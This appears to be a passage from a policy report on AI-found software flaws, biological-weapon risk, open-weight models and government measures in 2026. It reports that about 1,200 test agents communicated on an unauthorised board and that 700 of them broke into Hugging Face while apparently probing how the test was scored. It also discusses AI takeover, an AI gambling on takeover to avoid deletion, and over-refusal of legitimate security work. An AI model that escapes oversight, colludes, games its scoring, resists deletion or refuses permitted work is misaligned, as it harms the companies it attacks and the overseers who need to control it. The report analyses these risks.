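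Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these figures and found that they made the repair work look worse than it was. The larger number counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone had checked it. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws, about 12 per cent. VulnCheck's 217 covers only the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger.

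*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the dashboard's count of patched flaws at 421 in early September. So maintainers had repaired 208 more flaws in about two months, not 15. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take about three and a half years. The estimate is crude, because many of the reports were only weeks old and some describe nothing that needs repairing.

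Unnecessary reports are part of the problem. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner by November. They found that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess. Claude also overstates how severe flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two categories of severity, while maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Volunteers therefore have to spend time working out which of the flaws marked as severe are less urgent.

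Checking flaws carefully before reporting them may save time later. Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that verifies every finding before reporting it. The service has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. The sample is tiny and Cornelißen has a service to promote, but the result suggests that fewer, better reports could lead to more repairs.

Companies have done better with their own code, where they don't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already available to the public. In June OpenAI said that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed since March, across more than 30,000 codebases. Both figures come from the companies that sell the AI tools, and neither separates serious flaws from trivial ones.

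Most of the money also subsidises use of the models. Anthropic's $100 million in credits can help a maintainer write a patch, but the credits don't pay anyone to read the reports or answer complaints when a patch breaks something. Its $4 million in donations could pay for that work.

### Whether repairs fit inside the lag

In May Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. That average probably understates how long patching will take. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and if the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slower repairs.

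Deadlines for publishing flaws also indicate how long repairs take. Researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it later, to give maintainers time to write a patch and users time to install it. From January 2027, Anthropic will shorten these periods, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

| Period | 2026 | From January 2027 |
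|---|---|---|
| Time to repair a serious flaw before Anthropic publishes it | 90 days | 30 days |
| Time to repair any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

If a maintainer took two weeks to fix a flaw and users then took 45 days to install the fix, the repair would be finished in about two months, well within the lag of four to seven months that AISI reports. If the maintainer took the full 90 days, the repair would take about four and a half months, longer than the low end of that range. Both totals assume that the defender finds and reports the flaw on the first day of the lag. If a model found it in the third month, even the faster repair would finish after a four-month lag had ended.

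The rules allow users 45 days, but many may take longer. Commey says in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that nobody has measured how long defenders need to install protection. A cloud company can update its servers centrally, but a small firm might not notice that a patch exists, and a hospital might need its equipment supplier's approval to install one. Some old equipment will never get a patch because its manufacturer has stopped supporting it. Anthropic expects 30 days to be too short for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and says it will agree longer timetables with the suppliers.

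Anthropic is shortening the disclosure deadlines because different models increasingly find the same flaws, so delay is more dangerous now that a flaw is less likely to stay secret. But once a flaw is published, attackers know what to look for on every machine that still has it. A deadline that forces a supplier to release a fix may therefore expose the customers who are slowest to install it. Anthropic was already holding serious reports that had passed the old 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

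Some protections don't require a patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. A clinic could adopt these years before a capable open model appears, and they would help even against flaws that nobody has found yet. For organisations that can't patch quickly, these measures are probably worth more than a few months of access to a frontier model.

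### What attackers have done so far

The backlog has not yet led to a wave of attacks on AI-discovered flaws. VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, it confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3 per cent, which Todd says is roughly the rate for flaws in general. One security executive told him that attackers choose flaws for their practical value.

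These numbers are reassuring about published flaws, but most of the backlog is still secret. The numbers also exclude any flaw that attackers found themselves and used without being noticed. Most of the evidence comes from before or soon after GLM-5.3's release, so it can't show what criminals will do after a year with such a model.

Linking attacks to open models is even harder, because developers can't monitor downloaded copies. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved closed models, so it shows what AI can do to a real company but not what criminals do with open weights.

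### Why defence may win eventually

Buterin argues that developers can use AI to leave attackers nothing to find, which assumes that each version of a program has a limited number of flaws. Anthropic also expects important software to become much safer. Some of its partners already use Mythos to check new code before release. Anthropic suggests using models to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, which would remove many flaws at once.

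A hacking contest in Berlin gives the argument some support. Two days before it, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If all five had relied on that flaw, then independent experts were finding the same few weaknesses, and one fix stopped most of the entries. However, SiliconANGLE doesn't explain the withdrawals, and a popular browser has had far more scrutiny than the software in a water pump, so the same pattern may not hold there.

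Firefox also shows the main difficulty, which is that a program that passes a check by one model may still have flaws that the next model can find. Mozilla had already checked the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview then found more than ten times as many flaws. The lag between closed and open models does help defenders here. If they check each new version of a program with the best closed model, criminals using open models will have a weaker tool for the next few months, and the developer can check again before open models catch up. If each stronger model found fewer new flaws in the same program, that would be evidence that flaws are running out.

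Repairing most flaws may not be enough. Let p be the share of discoverable flaws that defenders have removed, and suppose an attacker's model independently finds n of the original flaws, any one of which would let the attacker in. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − p<sup>n</sup>. If the attacker finds five flaws, that chance is 41 per cent when defenders have removed 90 per cent of them, and about 5 per cent when they have removed 99 per cent. A good second line of defence would lower both numbers, but most of the benefit comes from the last flaws that defenders repair.

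Someone can expect defenders to win in the long run and still fear the next few years, because AI finds flaws in old code faster than people remove them and makes each unrepaired flaw easier to exploit. Anthropic accepts that this interim period brings new risks. A hospital that can't replace its scanners for ten years will still be running today's software after newer programs have become much safer.

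### Defenders whom closed services turn away

Supporters of open models say these models protect defenders whom closed services refuse to help. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can block legitimate security work by default, and OpenAI has measured the problem on requests for advanced security work. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, raised this to only 2 per cent, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent. The requests were unusually sensitive, and Blue users can still ask a model to search for flaws, review code or investigate a break-in.

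Anthropic's new programme is divided similarly. Its basic level for defenders blocked 46 of 50 attempts on a test of complex attacks, and the next level blocked none. Only organisations can apply for the higher level, and a review takes a few weeks, which is too long for anyone already under attack. Members must also let Anthropic keep their data to watch for misuse, although it plans to offer an exception. Teams that cannot share confidential records and independent researchers who need the higher level have good reason to want an open model, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

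Open models give excluded defenders a tool they would otherwise lack, but they are less useful for getting ahead of attackers. GLM-5.3 became available to excluded defenders and criminals on the same day. A defender who finds a flaw with it still has to get the flaw confirmed and a patch written, distributed and installed, while a criminal who finds a flaw can start trying to exploit it immediately.

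Closed developers can reach some of these defenders in another way. In August Anthropic began putting Mythos 5 into security products that return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch or an alert, and don't let the customer instruct the model directly. These products should suit small firms better than open weights would, because those firms may have nobody who can run a large model. They won't help a team that can't send its code to an outside company.

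## Whether defenders can prepare in time for biological weapons and uncontrolled AI agents

A few months of warning help defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can repair millions of computers by sending out one patch, but protecting as many people from a new virus requires making vaccines, masks or air filters and getting them to every person or building. Warning may also help less against AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that escape human control, because such an agent could resist attempts to stop it and defenders might not be able to trust the stronger AI they would use against it.

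### Why the lag buys less in biology

Amodei says attackers have an advantage over defenders in biology. In Anthropic's July statement, he worries that capable models could help people quickly make pandemic weapons from widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American government's effort to speed up the development and manufacture of Covid vaccines.

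That effort was exceptionally fast. Western regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. It took most of another year for half the world's population to get a first dose. Moderna had designed its vaccine within days of seeing the genome, so nearly all the time went on trials, manufacturing and delivery. A better AI model would have helped much less with those steps than with design.

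A head start is even less useful for vaccines if nobody knows which virus to expect. When a closed model first becomes able to help with a weapon, defenders learn that open models may soon do the same, but they don't learn what an attacker will make. They can use the lag better by working on protections against many viruses. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| Defence | Can it start before anyone knows the virus? | What takes the time | What four months might allow |
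|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine against one virus | Hardly | Trials, manufacturing, delivery | Very little |
| Stockpile of masks | Yes | Manufacturing | Supplies for hospital staff |
| Air filtration | Yes | Fitting equipment in many buildings | A start on the most crowded buildings |
| Disease surveillance | Yes | Arranging regular samples and laboratories | More testing where laboratories already exist |

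Suppose a country needs three years to install air filters in its schools and hospitals, and open models trail closed ones by four months. To finish before an open model becomes dangerous, the country has to start 32 months before a closed model becomes dangerous. The lag covers only four of the 36 months, so the country has to act on a forecast, as Toner recommended.

Disease surveillance might bring benefits soonest. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak twelve days earlier means an eighth as many people have caught the virus when the response begins.

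The lag may also be shorter in biology than it is on average, as the test results of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b suggested.

### How much AI helps

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* separates two dangers. AI could give more people the knowledge to cause harm with biology, and it could increase the harm a capable attacker can do.

The best public evidence on the danger from biological weapons comes from a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google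 and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three, as did five people without it.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
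| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main comparison therefore isn't good evidence that AI makes beginners worse, or that it doesn't help them.

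The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

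The trial's result could overstate or understate a beginner's chance of carrying out a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project, so a real beginner would face more obstacles. But the participants used 2025 models after four hours of training, and later models make fewer errors in this kind of work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

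Most of the evidence on stronger models comes from their developers. In September 2026 Anthropic described two levels of danger, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one.

In June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at the first level but not the second. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, with some uncertainty. Anthropic also judged in June that its weaker Sonnet 5 gives only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons.

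An outside review by MCNAIR found that the September verdict depended mostly on human testers, of whom perhaps fewer than ten were experts. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, stayed below the second level partly because of poor judgement. According to *CB Threat Models*, it made plans too complicated and couldn't reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. An attacker with enough expertise might be able to supply the missing judgement.

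A developer's warning is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests couldn't rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. Few participants in the laboratory trial completed its tasks, though they could use one of those models, Claude Opus 4.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The earlier trial tested beginners using older models, while Anthropic's reports mainly describe how experts judged newer ones. Neither can establish how many people would attempt an attack or how often they would succeed outside a supervised laboratory.

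### Whether a small attack would come first

Alexander is less worried than Amodei because most people who have tried bioterrorism were bad at it. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that the median death toll is zero among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He therefore expects somebody to use it to kill one or two people first, which would make governments panic and ban everything.

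Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism may be too rare for this. If somebody attempts an attack once every two years on average, and AI takes six months to go from slightly to extremely dangerous, the chance of any attempt in those six months is only about 22 per cent. He thinks AI would probably make attempts more frequent and deadlier, and that hacking would alarm governments in any case.

Even if the warning came, a ban would stop only future releases, and people might already have downloaded a model more dangerous than the first attacker had realised.

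### Controlling materials instead of models

An attacker would also have to obtain the materials that the trial's participants were given. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and refuse the dangerous ones. This check works the same way whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or none at all, so it doesn't depend on open models trailing closed ones. A government could probably require it much sooner than it could fit air filters in every school.

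Petropoulos and colleagues want more rigorous screening of DNA orders, and they want experts in each dangerous field to exchange information with the institutes that test AI. They point to the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, where scientists already review how new technologies affect the ban. Through a similar arrangement, DNA suppliers could learn what new models can do in time to change their checks.

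But screening has gaps. Nearly every supplier has to take part, because a customer refused by one company can try another. A list of known pathogens is less useful against a new design, the danger that Anthropic's second level describes. Governments can also restrict samples of dangerous pathogens, but most laboratory supplies have ordinary uses. If Amodei is right that widely available materials would be enough to make a biological weapon, controls on materials will catch fewer attackers than their supporters hope.

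### Publishing models that know less

A developer could also publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program first searched the training documents for terms linked to dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

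The filtered models did no better than random guessing on one version of a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, but they did as well as an unfiltered model on subjects outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas people could usually undo earlier protections within a few hundred steps.

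The protection also survived harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, though the same fine-tuning quickly undid the protections O'Brien and colleagues had added to other models after training.

But 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, so a determined attacker could run more. Good training text may be harder to get, since the documents and test questions behind this experiment cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues found a second protection that helped with this, but none of their defences withstood a combination of attacks. Their results also don't show what would happen with a model hundreds of times larger, which might be better at working out what its developer left out.

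Filtering training data seems to work better against biological weapons than against other dangers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. If so, it would be a poor way to stop an agent from deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

Amodei hopes that modular training, which Anthropic has studied with the company AE Studio, may be another way to make open models safer. Modular training is meant to keep some kinds of knowledge in separate parts of a model. A developer might then leave dangerous biology out of the public version and give the complete version to approved vaccine researchers. The public version would still have to resist attempts to restore the missing knowledge.

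Developers can check such protections by attacking their own models before release, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks. Petropoulos and colleagues report that OpenAI concluded the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than others already available. Testing an altered version was sensible, because hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release. But each dangerous model published makes a comparison with existing models easier to pass. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability and didn't present comparable tests.

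### Accepting biological risk for the sake of AI safety

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that open weights could be worth a large biological risk. He guessed that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid. He called this "a large tax in blood" and said he would not campaign for such a release.

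He still thought it would probably save lives overall. Researchers outside AI companies can retrain an open model and study its inner workings, which may help them learn to control more powerful AI. The public would also see sooner what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, so he thought even a small reduction in that chance would matter a great deal.

With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance that everyone dies by one in 80,000 saves 100,000 lives on average, so a benefit that seems tiny could outweigh the deaths Greenblatt expected. But relying on such a small change makes his conclusion fragile, because nobody can measure whether a release changes the risk by that much, or even whether it raises or lowers it. Open models may also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he counted as a probable downside.

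The main objection is that safety researchers may not need the largest open models. One critic replied that they had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's biggest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Developers could remove virology from small models with little loss of usefulness, since people often use them for narrow purposes such as coding. Greenblatt accepted that open weights would also be substantially less beneficial if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

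He didn't extend the argument to every future model. He thought open release would probably do more harm than good once models could greatly speed up AI research, or copy themselves and survive without human help.

### Whether stronger AI can contain uncontrolled AI

Alexander thinks that if an open model escaped, copied itself to many computers and started stealing money to pay for more, people would be in a fairly good position as long as the stronger closed models were aligned. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a superintelligent AI that tried to do harm would also stop one that was obeying a criminal or a rogue state, and that even open AI would then no longer threaten humanity's survival.

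Having more capable AI might not be enough for defenders, though. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that the owners of a defensive AI have to obey the law and are liable for what it does. If an escaped model, which would have no such restraint, is running on thousands of private computers, the defenders may not be allowed to break into them and delete it. Governments could give defenders special powers in advance, but an AI with permission to break into private computers would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

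*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is more pessimistic. It argues that if AI that can rapidly improve itself spreads to many owners, disaster follows even if each AI obeys its owner. The first group to control such an AI would therefore probably take drastic action to stop others from getting one. The lag would then be a chance to prevent anyone from catching up, which would require far more intervention than building defences or testing models.

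People also disagree about how much warning there would be. Astral Codex Ten compares a superintelligence to the Japanese forces before Pearl Harbor, since it would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that a weaker AI might act too soon, either because it misjudged its chances or because it expected its developer to delete it and so gambled on a takeover that would probably fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to develop gradually in most cases, which would make early detection useful.

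The first open agents to escape would also need a lot of hardware. A model as large as Kimi K3 can't run on a laptop, so companies that rent out powerful computers could shut down many of its copies. This protection will weaken as smaller models become more capable.

The best evidence so far about what frontier agents may do when control fails is the break-in at Hugging Face, which took place from 11 to 13 July 2026 during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. According to the *Brief independent investigation* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

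People did contain the agents, which were not trying to take over the world. But the agents were closed frontier models, the kind of stronger AI that Alexander counts on to protect people, so the lag between closed and open models gave Hugging Face no time to prepare for their attack.

OpenAI also didn't find out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential*, people playing senior American security officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because other countries' responses would depend on it. Working that out could be much harder with a downloaded model.

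Much less work exists on what to do after an AI escapes than on how to prevent it, according to Gruetzemacher (2026). As a last resort, a government could send another AI to hunt the escaped one, shut down parts of the internet, or destroy electronics over a large area with the pulse from a nuclear explosion, but each of these could do enormous damage and still fail. Gruetzemacher therefore wants infrastructure and institutions that could withstand such an incident, as well as plans to contain the AI. A hospital that can treat patients without the internet, for example, would be safer whether the escaped AI was open or closed.

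## What governments have done, and which measures can reach a model anyone can copy

Governments have so far used their strongest powers over AI on closed models. In June 2026 the United States forced two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days, and in August it drew up a scheme to review new closed models before release. No American rule stops a developer from publishing weights. Many officials want to encourage open models, and few measures work on a file anyone can copy.

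### American policy since 2024

In 2024 NTIA advised the federal government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. The first federal rule on model weights came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It was an export control, which can cover information and services as well as goods (Cremean 2026). Companies needed a licence to send the weights of an advanced closed model abroad, and officials would normally refuse one unless the destination was on a short list of allies.

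The rule left out every open-weight model, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. A developer could escape it by publishing the weights, which would make the model available to every country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but never formally repealed it. The rule was still in the regulations in July 2026, and the Commerce Department planned to replace it by the end of September, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

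President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a scheme in which developers would voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. An earlier version reportedly set that limit at 90 days, until companies lobbied against it. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, dates the order to 3 June, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, both give 2 June.

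Officials showed the scheme to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. It leaves out open models and places no restrictions on them after release. During a review, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model and log who used it. The White House doesn't plan to publish the scheme. Mitchell reported the next day that officials were considering adding open models later.

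Congress has mostly discussed promoting American open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced on 1 September, would encourage people to adopt these models and have the government regularly publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article calls this a double standard. The bill would not ban anyone from using a Chinese model.

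Other proposals target large developers. The bipartisan draft of 4 June, the Great American AI Act, would apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained the most powerful models. They would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A House bill proposed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026), though nobody could shut down an open model that way.

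### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. Anthropic now needed an export licence before any foreign person could use either model, even someone living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

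The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the directive on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with additional safeguards. None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for when to use it.

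The directive responded to worries about hacking, but it cut off people who protect computers. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, 18 days is between 9 and 15 per cent of the time defenders have before open models catch up. Meanwhile, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 13 June. It was weaker than Anthropic's models, but the American government couldn't withdraw it.

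### Europe, California and China

The European Union has the most developed law on this subject. Under its AI Act, companies that supply general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, among other duties. The Act gives open-source models a partial exemption, which *Unlocking the Weights* (Cooley, 2026) describes as notable, since many laws don't yet treat open and closed models differently. Suppliers of exempt models don't have to write technical documentation, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A company that publishes weights under a licence restricting their use may not qualify for the exemption.

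The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations does. Developers of these models must test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, even if they publish the weights.

This limit can miss capable open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 fell below it, at roughly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, despite being about as capable as Grok 4. The European Commission can designate a model below the limit, but it first has to notice that the model is dangerous.

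The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission can fine a developer, or order it to withdraw or recall a model. The developer of a closed model can obey a recall, but Moonshot could delete only its own copy of an open model, not the copies other people have downloaded.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. Since January 2026 California has required developers of frontier models to publish information about the models' risks. The heaviest duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The law makes no exception for open weights, but nobody needs the state's permission to publish them. A start-up that adapts somebody else's open model is unlikely to reach either threshold. For three years, the Great American AI Act would block new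 state rules on how companies develop frontier models, though states could still regulate how people use them.

China's government publicly supports open models. In his July speech on open-source AI, President Xi Jinping promised to help developing countries use AI, according to the Atlantic Council. The day before, twenty-nine countries had founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. But R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that China appears to be considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits could end the release of the best open models even if the United States does nothing.

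| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NTIA's advice to monitor open weights (2024) | No federal ban on publishing weights has followed |
| Export rule on closed weights (January 2025) | Unenforced, and still in the regulations in July 2026; a replacement was due by 30 September |
| Executive order (2 June 2026) | Testing remains voluntary |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June) | Lifted on 30 June |
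| Testing scheme (August) | Unpublished; no confirmed extension to open models |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Advanced in September; no reported enactment |
| Great American AI Act | Draft |
| American AI Security Act (mandatory review by the NSA) | Introduced in November |
| EU AI Act | In force, with full duties for open models that pose systemic risk |
| California's disclosure law | In force for open and closed models |
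| China's support for open models | Official policy, with limits reportedly under consideration |

### What each measure can reach

A measure against dangerous open models has to deal with foreign developers, since the strongest open models are Chinese. It also has to work after a model is released, and it should burden legitimate users as little as possible. The answers in the table are rough judgements.

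| Measure | Does it reach foreign developers? | Does it work after release? | Main cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | Only through customers in the country with the ban | Only on people who obey it | Higher prices and less choice |
| Testing before release | Only if they cooperate | It can warn people but can't withdraw the model | Delay |
| Export controls on chips | Yes | Mainly by slowing the next model | Less computing power in restricted countries |
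| Action against distillation | Partly | Only by slowing the next model | More checks on customers |
| Duties on hosting services | Through companies that host their models | Yes, for hosted copies | Less privacy and some refused work |
| Public funding of defences | It doesn't need to | Yes | Taxes |

### Bans on use

In July the White House reportedly preferred banning specific Chinese models to banning all of them (The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*). *Where the Weight Lies* (Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

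The easiest measure would be to forbid American companies to use a named model, but people modify open models and publish them under new names. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks what would happen to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a modified version hosted in Europe. Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi K2.5, is an example of the first. Officials would have to decide how much retraining makes a model American, and work out the origin of models whose makers hadn't disclosed it.

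A ban on an open model would mostly burden people who pose no danger. The start-up investor Y Combinator surveyed founders in its network, and nearly half of those who answered used open-weight models in their products. On 25 August, open models processed 54 per cent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, according to the Global Times. A criminal could ignore the ban and keep using the model on a private computer.

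A ban makes more sense when a model endangers the people who use it. If officials suspect that a Chinese model writes insecure code, they can ban it from government offices and power stations, whose managers will obey. Such a rule could be narrow, and nobody would have to trace every copy.

Administration officials have also discussed a milder measure, which would make American companies say on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times in November (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would be one of the companies affected. The plan might embarrass companies into switching to American models, but the government would learn nothing from it about criminals.

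Stopping American developers from publishing weights would reach even fewer of the models at issue. An article in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would leave the rest of the world building on Chinese models. Export controls on open weights would work much like a ban on publishing them, because developers would have to check who each user was. An earlier Just Security article argues that such controls would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home.

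### Testing before release

The main advantage of pre-release testing over a ban on use is that officials can decide what to do before a model becomes impossible to withdraw. The August scheme lacks this advantage because it covers only closed models, which their developers can withdraw after release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk.

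If open models lag closed ones by four months, a 30-day review that delays only closed models would also use up about a quarter of that lag, unless defenders could use the model during the review. The scheme provides early access for "trusted partners", but Axios reports that it is unclear who they will be and whether any foreign governments will qualify.

American officials can't make Moonshot delay a release in China. The EU has somewhat more influence, because a company that wants to sell services to European businesses has a reason to do the required tests. A developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe has less reason to do them.

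### Export controls on chips

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if they apply at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the most obvious one. They are physical objects that few companies can make, and a developer needs thousands of them, whereas weights are a file that anyone can copy. Of the measures in the table, chip controls do the most to limit what an uncooperative foreign developer can train.

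Export controls on chips work slowly, and governments change their minds about them. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia recorded a loss of $5.5 billion. Sales resumed three months later. In January 2026 the department began considering exports of the more powerful H200 case by case, according to the National Law Review. One condition was that companies renting out the chips promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. It isn't obvious how that promise would apply to a customer who puts the weights on a public website.

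Stout wants the government to abandon export controls that fail to meet their aims. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite the controls, but they might have been closer without them, and nobody can measure how much difference the controls made. Whether the controls failed also depends on their aim, because controls that didn't keep China far behind could still have given defenders an extra month or two.

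Chip controls do very little to stop people from using a model that is already public. They may limit how many copies someone can run in a restricted country, but a criminal elsewhere can rent the chips.

### Action against distillation

Closed developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are and closing accounts that collect suspicious numbers of answers. Governments can help them share information about such accounts and can punish companies that break the law. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could impose sanctions on Chinese AI companies that stole American intellectual property through distillation. By mid-November it had not restricted or punished any of them, according to the Hindustan Times.

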